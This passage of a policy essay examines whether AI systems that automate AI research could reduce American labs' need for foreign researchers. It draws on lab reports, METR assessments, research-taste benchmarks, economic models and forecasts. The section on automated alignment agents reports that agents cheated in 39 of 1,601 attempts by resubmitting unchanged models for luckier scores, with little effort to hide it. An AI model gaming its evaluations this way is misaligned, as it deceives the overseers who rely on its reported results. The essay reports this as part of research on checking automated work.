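Researchers who settle may gain another kind of influence, which Hirschman called voice. Those who become citizens can vote, lobby and criticise the government without risking deportation. Some may do so on behalf of the countries they came from, although they have no obligation to.

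Qian's case shows that settlement is not always secure. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had applied for citizenship when he lost his clearance. He left because the American government drove him out, not because his home country recalled him. The government could do the same to a settled researcher who is not yet a citizen, even after many years in an American lab.

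## Tests of how much AI research AI systems can do

Meiji Japan could let its foreign engineers go once its own graduates could do the same work. American labs might likewise replace foreign researchers with AI systems, as claim 4 predicts. How soon they could do so depends on which parts of a researcher's job the systems already do well.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model gives worse answers when it reads a very long document. She has to decide whether the question is worth her time, design an experiment, write the code, run it and interpret the results. She also judges which of her colleagues' proposals deserve computing power. AI systems are now very good at writing the code and at running experiments towards a fixed goal. There is less evidence on how well they choose questions and judge proposals, and most of it is unfavourable.

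### Writing code and running experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code. Engineers also have to review what the models write, and this has become a bottleneck. An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

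Anthropic gives every new model the same small research task. The model must make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result does not mean that real training runs would speed up 52 times.

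Models can also find the causes of failures. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, which Anthropic thinks would normally have been two to three days. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26 percent to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. However, another copy of Claude judged the results, and staff may have changed the kinds of tasks they gave Claude.

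These are a company's reports on its own product, but outside testers see a similar trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, close to the longest its tests could measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models' abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

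### Research on problems with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents a task that covers most of a researcher's job. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to find ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving people, agreeing with users' false beliefs and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about half an hour, got a score and tried again.

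For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers.

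The comparison favored the agents. They could see their scores and improve their methods, and the winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so its success was probably due partly to luck. The human researchers each submitted an idea and could not revise it.

In another experiment, more relevant to whether labs need people, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. Experienced people apparently added little by setting the direction, which is supposed to be one of their main advantages over AI systems. However, they had already chosen the ten problems and decided how to measure results.

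Each agent also cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The agents' figure leaves out the cost of the chips that trained the models.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. The agents did not try very hard to avoid detection. A lab using agents that hid their cheating better would need people, or other AI systems it trusted, to check their work.

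An earlier experiment tested agents on a harder problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents propose ideas, run experiments and learn from the results. A score of 0 percent meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. Nine agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

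AI systems can also produce original ideas about famous problems. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT on October 16, 2026, with no human input. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving up to three of those choices. Many computer scientists had assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of choices, and the algorithm proved them wrong. But people had posed the problem long before, and anyone with the right training can check the answer.

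### Choosing the next step

Most research questions have no score to aim for. To test how well its models handle such questions, Anthropic reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and had them suggest what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

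Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, suggested something better than the human researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher did badly, so it also tested 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. The models' suggestions were better in only about 20 percent of those.

If one in ten of a researcher's decisions were poor and the rest strong, a model with these success rates would have the better idea in about 24 percent of cases (0.1 × 64 + 0.9 × 20). It would be useful to consult, but a lab that always followed its suggestions would usually do worse than one that followed the researcher's. The judge also had to guess how the model's suggestion would have turned out, because it was shown only the outcome of the researcher's choice.

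### Judging research proposals

The most careful test of research taste comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that researchers felt strongly about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points.

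This left 92 pairs in which one proposal should have been clearly better. Even so, another researcher would prefer the same proposal only an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the proposal the researchers preferred in 60 percent of the pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 may have been hardly better than chance.

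Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those 74 were among the 92, it must have got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that one reason is that models pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers its question. Two proposals can both answer a question and still differ greatly in how likely they are to work. A fault this specific might be fairly easy to correct in later models.

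Newer models have not closed the gap. Sarah Wang repeated the test with three of them in November 2026, and one scored below chance while the other two scored close to chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). All three do very well on tests of coding and science, so the skill does not seem to improve automatically as models get better at other tasks.

The labels in TASTE are opinions, however. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced useful findings, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could occasionally have been right. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project, avoids this by testing whether models can predict how quickly papers gain citations. Frontier models also did poorly on this test, though its researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of a paper's worth.

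Agents needed no human direction in Chen and colleagues' experiments, even though models are poor judges of proposals. This is probably because each attempt took only half an hour of training on one chip, and an agent that can try 150 methods doesn't need to predict which will work. When one experiment occupies thousands of chips for weeks, a lab can run only a few, so having a person who chooses them well matters much more. Similarly, Chen and colleagues say that in their own field, some failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time, and that agents would improve more slowly if they had to wait that long for each result.

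### Trials of how much AI speeds people up

Tests of separate skills don't show how much faster AI makes a whole research team. A speed-up is the time a job takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so a job that falls from six hours to three has a speed-up of 2. Since nobody can do the same job twice without learning from the first attempt, the fairest way to measure a speed-up is to choose at random which jobs or people get the AI.

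METR ran a well-known trial of this kind with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. AI tools made them about 20 percent slower, a speed-up factor of roughly 0.8. The models used are now far out of date, and METR had trouble repeating the trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that from August 2025 a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

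Such refusals make the estimate too low. If five of ten developers work twice as fast with AI and the other five gain nothing, the average speed-up is 1.5. If four of the five who benefit refuse to join, the average among the remaining six is about 1.2. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time people who had several AI agents working at once. According to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the new estimates were between 1.04 and 1.2, and METR thought they were biased downwards.

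In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model, using either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, working 1.8 times as fast.

This is the improvement from one model to another, so the speed-up over working without AI should be larger if Opus 4.6 helped at all. The result comes from a small pilot on a single task with a clear measure of success. People doing less well-defined research might gain much less from the newer model.

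### What staff say

Labs often ask their employees how much AI increases their productivity. According to wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, an earlier Anthropic system card (the report that a lab publishes with a new model) gave a median estimate of 2 times among heavy users and a mean above 3. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. By the autumn, staff were informally reporting a roughly 12-fold speed-up from internal models, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

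The trend is probably real, but the figures are likely too high. Respondents have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, which gets harder the longer it has been since they worked that way. One Anthropic employee had not personally written any code for about five months. Employees also use Claude for work they would otherwise never have done, such as fixing old faults, and may count this as extra output even if it adds little to the research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Without AI, the company would probably not have spent that long on them.

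Anthropic thinks the true figure in March was somewhat below 4. METR (2026) was more critical of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was low. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its question wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers about productivity.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

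From August to October 2026, METR had staff inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use.

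The team relied partly on an index that combines many test results into one score for each model. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's successive models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

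The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models, or that the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress were too low.

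In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this estimate. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

Anthropic had been slightly more cautious in a public document in August, writing that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in a private version of that document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

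In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then used METR's work to estimate that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration, and they shortened their forecasts sharply as a result. One calculation that gives about this number assumes that the causes multiply, so AI's share of a doubling is 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74. For the 1.3 and 3 that METR also thought possible, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4.

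Speeding up a lab's overall progress by a factor of 1.7 or 2 requires a much larger speed-up in its researchers' work. Suppose models normally improve by two points a year, one from extra computing power for training and one from better methods. If extra computing power still supplies one point, a gain of four points requires three from better methods, three times as many as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally for discovering better methods, and the computing power for tests stays the same, finding them three times as fast takes nine times as much labour.

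Cotra uses this reasoning to estimate that AI initially had to speed up researchers' work by 4 to 9 times. Because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, she puts the figure now needed at around 10. This is close to the 12 that staff report, but she says the estimate is very uncertain, and one could easily choose assumptions that gave 5 or 20. The staff may have judged how fast they were working partly from how fast their models were improving, in which case the two figures would not be independent.

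### Whether labs still compete for researchers

Even a tenfold speed-up does not by itself make a lab less dependent on its foreign researchers. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, half of them from abroad, and AI makes each of them ten times as productive. If the 50 foreign researchers leave, the lab can do the work of 500 people instead of 1,000. That is five times what it did before it had AI, but half of what a rival with the same AI and a full staff can do. The lab's dependence falls only when AI systems can do useful research without a person directing them, as the agents did in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

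In 2026 the labs still appeared to want people. After Anthropic's staff had reported working several times faster, OpenAI lobbied for foreign researchers and Anthropic warned investors about recruitment, though both companies had other reasons to do so.

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic also reported a shortage, writing that they had far more promising ideas in alignment, their field, than people to work on them. They gave this as a reason to automate the research. A lab short of researchers can therefore try to automate the work as well as hire more people.

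Cotra's calculation assumes that Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate. If so, the lab is not yet shrinking its staff, even though AI is adding to its research capacity much faster than new employees are. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up its research this much. An official who cares mainly about the pace of progress may therefore already see better AI as more effective than more visas.

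It is harder to tell whether the labs are competing for fewer people. If they were, a lab would probably raise pay for its most valued researchers and hire fewer new ones, but its total headcount could still grow if it was also hiring salespeople and engineers. The H-1B counts don't answer the question for foreign researchers either, because they don't show how many researchers a lab hired in 2026.

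If demand falls, it will probably fall first for junior researchers. Anthropic says its researchers typically start with tasks someone else has specified, then work towards goals that leave the method open, and eventually decide which problems are worth working on. Claude now does much of the early-career work, but the company still sees research taste as a human advantage. A new PhD who writes excellent code therefore has less to offer than a few years ago, unless the lab will pay for the time it takes to develop good judgement.

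That would reduce the labs' need for the newcomers whom hostile policies deter most easily. A lab that relied on a few dozen settled senior researchers could manage for some years without new graduates from abroad, but it would later have trouble replacing them unless AI systems had developed research taste by then.

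## Economic models of whether automation replaces foreign researchers

Economists can estimate how much research a lab would lose without its foreign staff with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amounts of its inputs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combine three inputs into a lab's research effort: human researchers, AI systems that do research, and computing power for experiments.

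The elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour measures how much a lab changes its mix of the two when their relative price changes. If researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the cost of AI labour, a lab will use 2 percent more AI labour per researcher when the elasticity is 2, and 0.5 percent more when it is 0.5.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When inputs are complements, a shortage of one limits what the other can produce. At an elasticity of zero, a lab needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs one driver for every car on the road.

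### A lab that loses 600 of its 1,000 researchers

Take an imaginary lab with 1,000 researchers, 600 of them foreign-born, and suppose all 600 leave. If the lab has no AI labour, it loses 60 percent of its research labour. If it has AI systems that do as much work as 9,000 researchers, the loss depends on how human and AI labour combine:

| How the two kinds of labour combine | Fall in output |
|---|---|
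| Perfect substitutes | 6% |
| Cobb-Douglas, with a weight of 0.2 on human judgement | 17% |
| Fixed proportions | 60% |

If human and AI labour are perfect substitutes, the lab's total labour is their sum, which falls from 10,000 to 9,400. A Cobb-Douglas function raises each input to a power and multiplies the results, and its elasticity of substitution is 1. If human judgement has a weight of 0.2, cutting the staff to 40 percent reduces output to 0.4^0.2, or 83 percent, of its former level. If every project needs a person to judge it, 40 percent of the staff can judge only 40 percent as many projects, and the AI systems' extra capacity goes unused.

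The weight of 0.2 is a guess, but spending can help us estimate the real one. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the research budget equals its weight. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training AI models. With a weight of one third, losing the 600 would reduce output by 26 percent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a weight of 0.7 for all cognitive labour, based on labour's share of research spending across the American economy. If people still did all the cognitive labour, the loss would be 47 percent.

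The weight on human labour in these models should fall as labs spend more on AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not say how large the share had become, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what labs spend this way. If labs published that spending and what they pay researchers, outsiders could estimate how much the labs still depend on people.

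### When some tasks still need people

Perfect substitution has the odd implication that enough weak researchers can always match a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If researchers were perfect substitutes, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

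Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, of which AI can do some and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of 0.61 taken from an earlier model of AI and economic growth. Applying Tadepalli's formula to the imaginary lab gives these losses when the 600 researchers leave:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to 9,000 researchers | AI labour equal to 90,000 researchers |
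|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28% | 48% |
| 95% | 6% | 14% |

More AI labour raises a lab's total output, but it also increases the percentage of that output lost when researchers leave, because the tasks that only people can do limit output more. The lab depends less on its researchers when AI learns to do more kinds of task. Cheaper and faster AI systems could therefore make American labs more dependent on foreign researchers for a while, if those systems were still poor at some essential part of the job.

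In Tadepalli's model, output has a ceiling proportional to the number of human researchers. Losing 60 percent of them lowers the ceiling by 60 percent, however much AI labour the lab has. The ceiling rises, and can rise quickly, as AI takes over more tasks. If people had to do 20 percent of the tasks before the departures, the ceiling would return to its original level once that share fell to 14 percent.

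To estimate how quickly this happens, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. If progress continued at that pace despite the departures, the share would fall from 20 to 14 percent in about seven weeks.

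A rival that had the same AI and had kept all its staff would also have improved over those seven weeks, and its ceiling would still be two and a half times as high. Officials might not worry about losing the researchers if they consider only how short seven weeks is.

The seven-week estimate also assumes that a task's length is a good measure of how hard it is for AI. Research taste is probably an exception. Choosing the better of two research proposals takes much less time than writing a large program, but the newest models are far worse at it. If a few short tasks like this are hard to automate, people could remain essential for much longer than the time-horizon trend implies.

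### Shortages of computing power

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labs can replace computing power for experiments with more labour. They used 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each lab's research computing power per employee with the price of labour relative to computing power.

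They tried two versions of the production function and got opposite answers:

| What labour combines with | Estimated elasticity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computing power | 2.58 | Easy to substitute |
| Experiments close to the size of the lab's largest models | −0.10 | Fixed proportions |

A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

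The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a unit of computing power and the other uses the price of a large experiment. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and labs spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if it can easily replace labour. But the labs' largest models also grew enormously. If the price of computing power halves while a large experiment needs ten times as much of it, each experiment costs five times as much. Labs spent more of their budgets on experiments even though the price of each was rising faster than wages, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

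Whitfill and Wu had better data for the raw computing version. But if that version were right, accounting for the size of the labs' models should not have changed the answer, and it did. The estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just on the side of complements, when they calculated the price of computing power differently in one check.

Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each lab used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the lab used for training. They based this on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used about 90 percent of the computing power for research and development. An error of the same size every year would not affect the elasticity. But if the true ratio changed over the decade, both elasticity estimates could be wrong, especially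 the one for large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

Whitfill and Wu assumed a future AI system that replaces human researchers perfectly, so neither estimate shows whether AI can replace foreign researchers. They asked whether a lab with unlimited labour of this kind would run short of computing power. If it would, foreign researchers would matter less. If the imaginary lab had only enough computing power to keep 5,000 researchers busy, it could go from 10,000 researchers to 9,400 without losing any research output. The lab would need its human researchers again if AI systems were bad at choosing experiments.

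### How a lead could grow

AI that improves AI research might keep speeding up progress without more researchers or chips. Economists test for this by estimating how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If it doubles more than once, each round of progress makes the next one faster. If it doubles less than once, progress slows because new ideas get harder to find.

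Two estimates come from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. As Tadepalli summarises them, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the figure between 1 and 4, while Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Both calculations assume that AI has already automated all AI research, so neither shows how soon a lab could do without people.

Tadepalli's model doesn't assume full automation. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI both gains efficiency and takes over human tasks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency, almost exactly at the threshold, and 3.45 for the takeover of human tasks. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. AI took over human tasks fast enough in 85 percent of all the simulations, so the need for people was an obstacle less often than efficiency was. Tadepalli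 warns against treating the 49 percent as a probability, and the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

Neither of Tadepalli's conditions includes the number of human researchers, so losing 600 of them would delay an acceleration but would not determine whether one eventually happened.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. They used an index of AI ability on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, and calculated that self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain while its models improved by 16 points, or about 9 percent per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the gain per point seems to be rising, so the average could understate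 the current effect.

They also describe how an acceleration could stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. Further progress would then depend on the people working on the other process, whether foreign-born or not.

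If AI progress kept accelerating, a small lead would become much more valuable. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with one six months behind. If AI ability doubles every year, the leader always has about 1.4 times the follower's ability. If successive doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, that ratio is about 1.4 after the first year but reaches 4.8 less than 11 months later.

Cunningham and colleagues give the American government as an example of an actor that could gain vastly superior capabilities in this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid technological progress would also lead to an "industrial explosion", in which industry expands at an increasing rate. A country that started this well before the others might also outgrow them economically. It would then gain power over those countries while needing their researchers less and less.

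### Forecasts of when labs could do without people

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI development substantially. They define it roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best researchers in the world without any AI.

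A company that prefers AI alone to people alone might still do better with both, but it could not run on AI alone if any essential task still needed a person. If the forecast is right, the fixed-proportions case would therefore no longer apply by the end of 2027, and the imaginary lab's loss would be closer to 6 percent than to 60.

Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Extending the recent improvement in AI research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up reported by lab staff gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to versions that match METR's estimate for Anthropic, gives February 2027.

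These forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's forecast for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly, and the forecasters felt somewhat more confident. Yet even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of the acceleration they believed they saw three months later. All three updates moved the dates earlier. That counts against the group being simply too excitable, but a method that underestimated the acceleration by so much could also produce dates that are too early.

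In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day as the November forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they argue that most tests of automated research use tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on such tasks and its results on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

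This is a strong objection to the 2027 date, because the METR estimate behind that date also concerns well-specified tasks. The objection is also consistent with the poor results on research taste. But a failed paper in 2026 is only weak evidence about agents a year later, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

They also argue that people and organisations change too slowly for AI to transform society as fast as its abilities grow. This argument is more persuasive for hospitals and courts than for frontier labs, which build the systems and can reorganise their own research around them. A lab might stop needing foreign researchers years before most of the economy has adapted to AI.

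### States that no longer need people's cooperation

Some writers argue more broadly that automation would end governments' need for people in general. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for labour, taxes and soldiers. For instance, governments had a reason to pay for schools because they needed educated workers. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose much of its reason to look after its people, even if nobody intended this.

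Their main comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) uses the same comparison and applies it to migration in a footnote. It argues that the "main incentive to allow immigration" is economic benefit, which exists only while people do economically useful work. This argument is close to claim 4 but covers all immigrants.

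*The Intelligence Curse* also explains that labs go to such trouble over individual researchers because talent is rare and hard for outsiders to judge, and because the best people often care about things other than money. A lab could copy an AI researcher as many times as its chips allowed, and the copies would have no families abroad and no home country whose treatment might make them leave.

The evidence for the comparison with oil is mixed. Many studies find that oil makes governments less accountable, but some good ones find no effect, or an effect only in certain periods or places. *The Intelligence Curse* itself names Norway as a country whose oil has benefited nearly everyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts also assume uninterrupted technological progress, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). If a chip shortage or an agreed pause halted progress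 halfway, governments would still need people for whatever AI couldn't do.

Foreign researchers would lose their influence more easily than citizens. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit ways people control a government, such as voting, from the implicit pressure that comes from the government's need for them. Americans whose work AI has taken over can still vote. Chinese or Indian researchers on work visas can't, so once labs no longer need their work, officials would have very little reason to care what they think.

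### Who would still matter to a lab

Automation could lead labs to want fewer researchers but value each one more. With the weight of 0.2 on human judgement, raising AI labour from 9,000 to 90,000 makes one additional researcher about six times as valuable. Labs might then lobby harder for the few people with exceptional research taste.

That would do little to restrain policy towards other countries. A government could give 200 outstanding researchers green cards and refuse everyone else. It would treat those researchers well, as the narrow reading of claim 3 predicts, but it would not need the goodwill of their home countries or of the next generation of students.

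Americans could also fill some of the vacant posts. Suppose the imaginary lab replaces all 600 foreign researchers with Americans who are 80 percent as good. Its human labour falls by 12 percent. If human labour has a weight of 0.2, output falls by 2.5 percent. If the lab needs people in fixed proportion to its other inputs, output falls by the full 12 percent. The 80 percent figure is invented, and the German universities that had to replace dismissed scientists show that replacements can be much weaker. But a lab that needed only 100 people would find it easier to fill its posts with excellent Americans than one that needed 1,000.

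Until a lab has automated its research, though, it needs people to build the automation, and many of them are foreign. Suppose a lab loses the 600 when it is a year away from automating its research. With the weight of one third, its pace falls by 26 percent and the remaining year becomes 16 months. If its pace falls by 47 percent, the year becomes almost 23 months. Either delay would hurt the lab badly, because a lead of a few months could grow into a large one.

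Foreign researchers' leverage might therefore peak shortly before it disappears. They would have to act together to use it, and many could not stay in the country for long without their jobs. If they left one at a time, other American labs would probably hire most of them. Their threat to leave would be more serious if a rival country could offer them enough computing power to finish the work there, since they would take their knowledge of the methods with them.

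Rivals may automate their research too. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company built a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the model itself. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI star researchers will be available to anyone with enough money for chips. The United States would then no longer need foreign researchers, but it would also lose much of its lead and have to be careful with China because of China's own strength.

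Other sending countries would gain much less from this. India would lose the influence it gets from supplying researchers, whether or not China caught up, and could not replace it without enough chips to run the same AI. Among countries with the technology, how many AI researchers each could run would depend on how many chips it had. The American government might come to care more about good relations with countries that make chips or supply energy than with those that train researchers.

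### How expected automation changes decisions now

If Copeland is right that expected benefits restrain a state, restraint could weaken before any lab has automated its research. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process, "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals who expect AI to take over a skill stop investing in it. This leaves fewer skilled people and makes automation both more likely and more necessary.

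The effect should be strongest for students. Suppose a student arriving now will be ready for lab work in five years and will then work for ten, while a current researcher could work for ten years starting now. An official wants to know how many of each person's working years will be useful, meaning that they begin before AI makes human researchers unnecessary.

| Chance each year that AI makes human researchers unnecessary | Useful years expected from a current researcher | Useful years expected from a new student |
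|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 0.5 |

Raising the chance from 5 to 30 percent cuts the current researcher's value by 60 percent and the student's by more than 90 percent. An official who believed the 2027 forecasts could try to keep current researchers satisfied but see almost no reason to admit more students.

Uncertainty about when AI research will be automated is a good reason to admit foreign students. Forecasts can shift by a year or more within months. If the government turns students away and automation comes late, the country will be short of researchers in the 2030s and will need years to train more. If it admits them and automation comes early, the country will have some well-educated people it didn't need for AI research. The second mistake does much less harm, so a government unsure of the timing would admit students as a kind of insurance.

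Such expectations don't explain the visa policies of 2025 and 2026. The $100,000 fee came more than a year before the November forecast, and the administration defended it with arguments about wages and American jobs. But officials who already wanted fewer foreign workers could cite the forecasts as another reason, which would weaken the labs' case that they need foreign talent to keep their lead. The labs also weaken that case when they tell investors that AI will soon do most of their research.

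Forecasts of automation could also change what foreign students and governments do now. A student in Bangalore who expects AI to do the work of junior researchers by 2032 has less reason to spend five years on an American doctorate, however welcoming the United States is. A government that expects to lose the influence it has from supplying researchers has a reason to use it early, for example by demanding access to American models or chips while the labs still want those researchers. The Chinese government had other reasons for advising AI specialists to avoid the United States, but the sooner a government expects automation, the less it gains by waiting to impose such limits.
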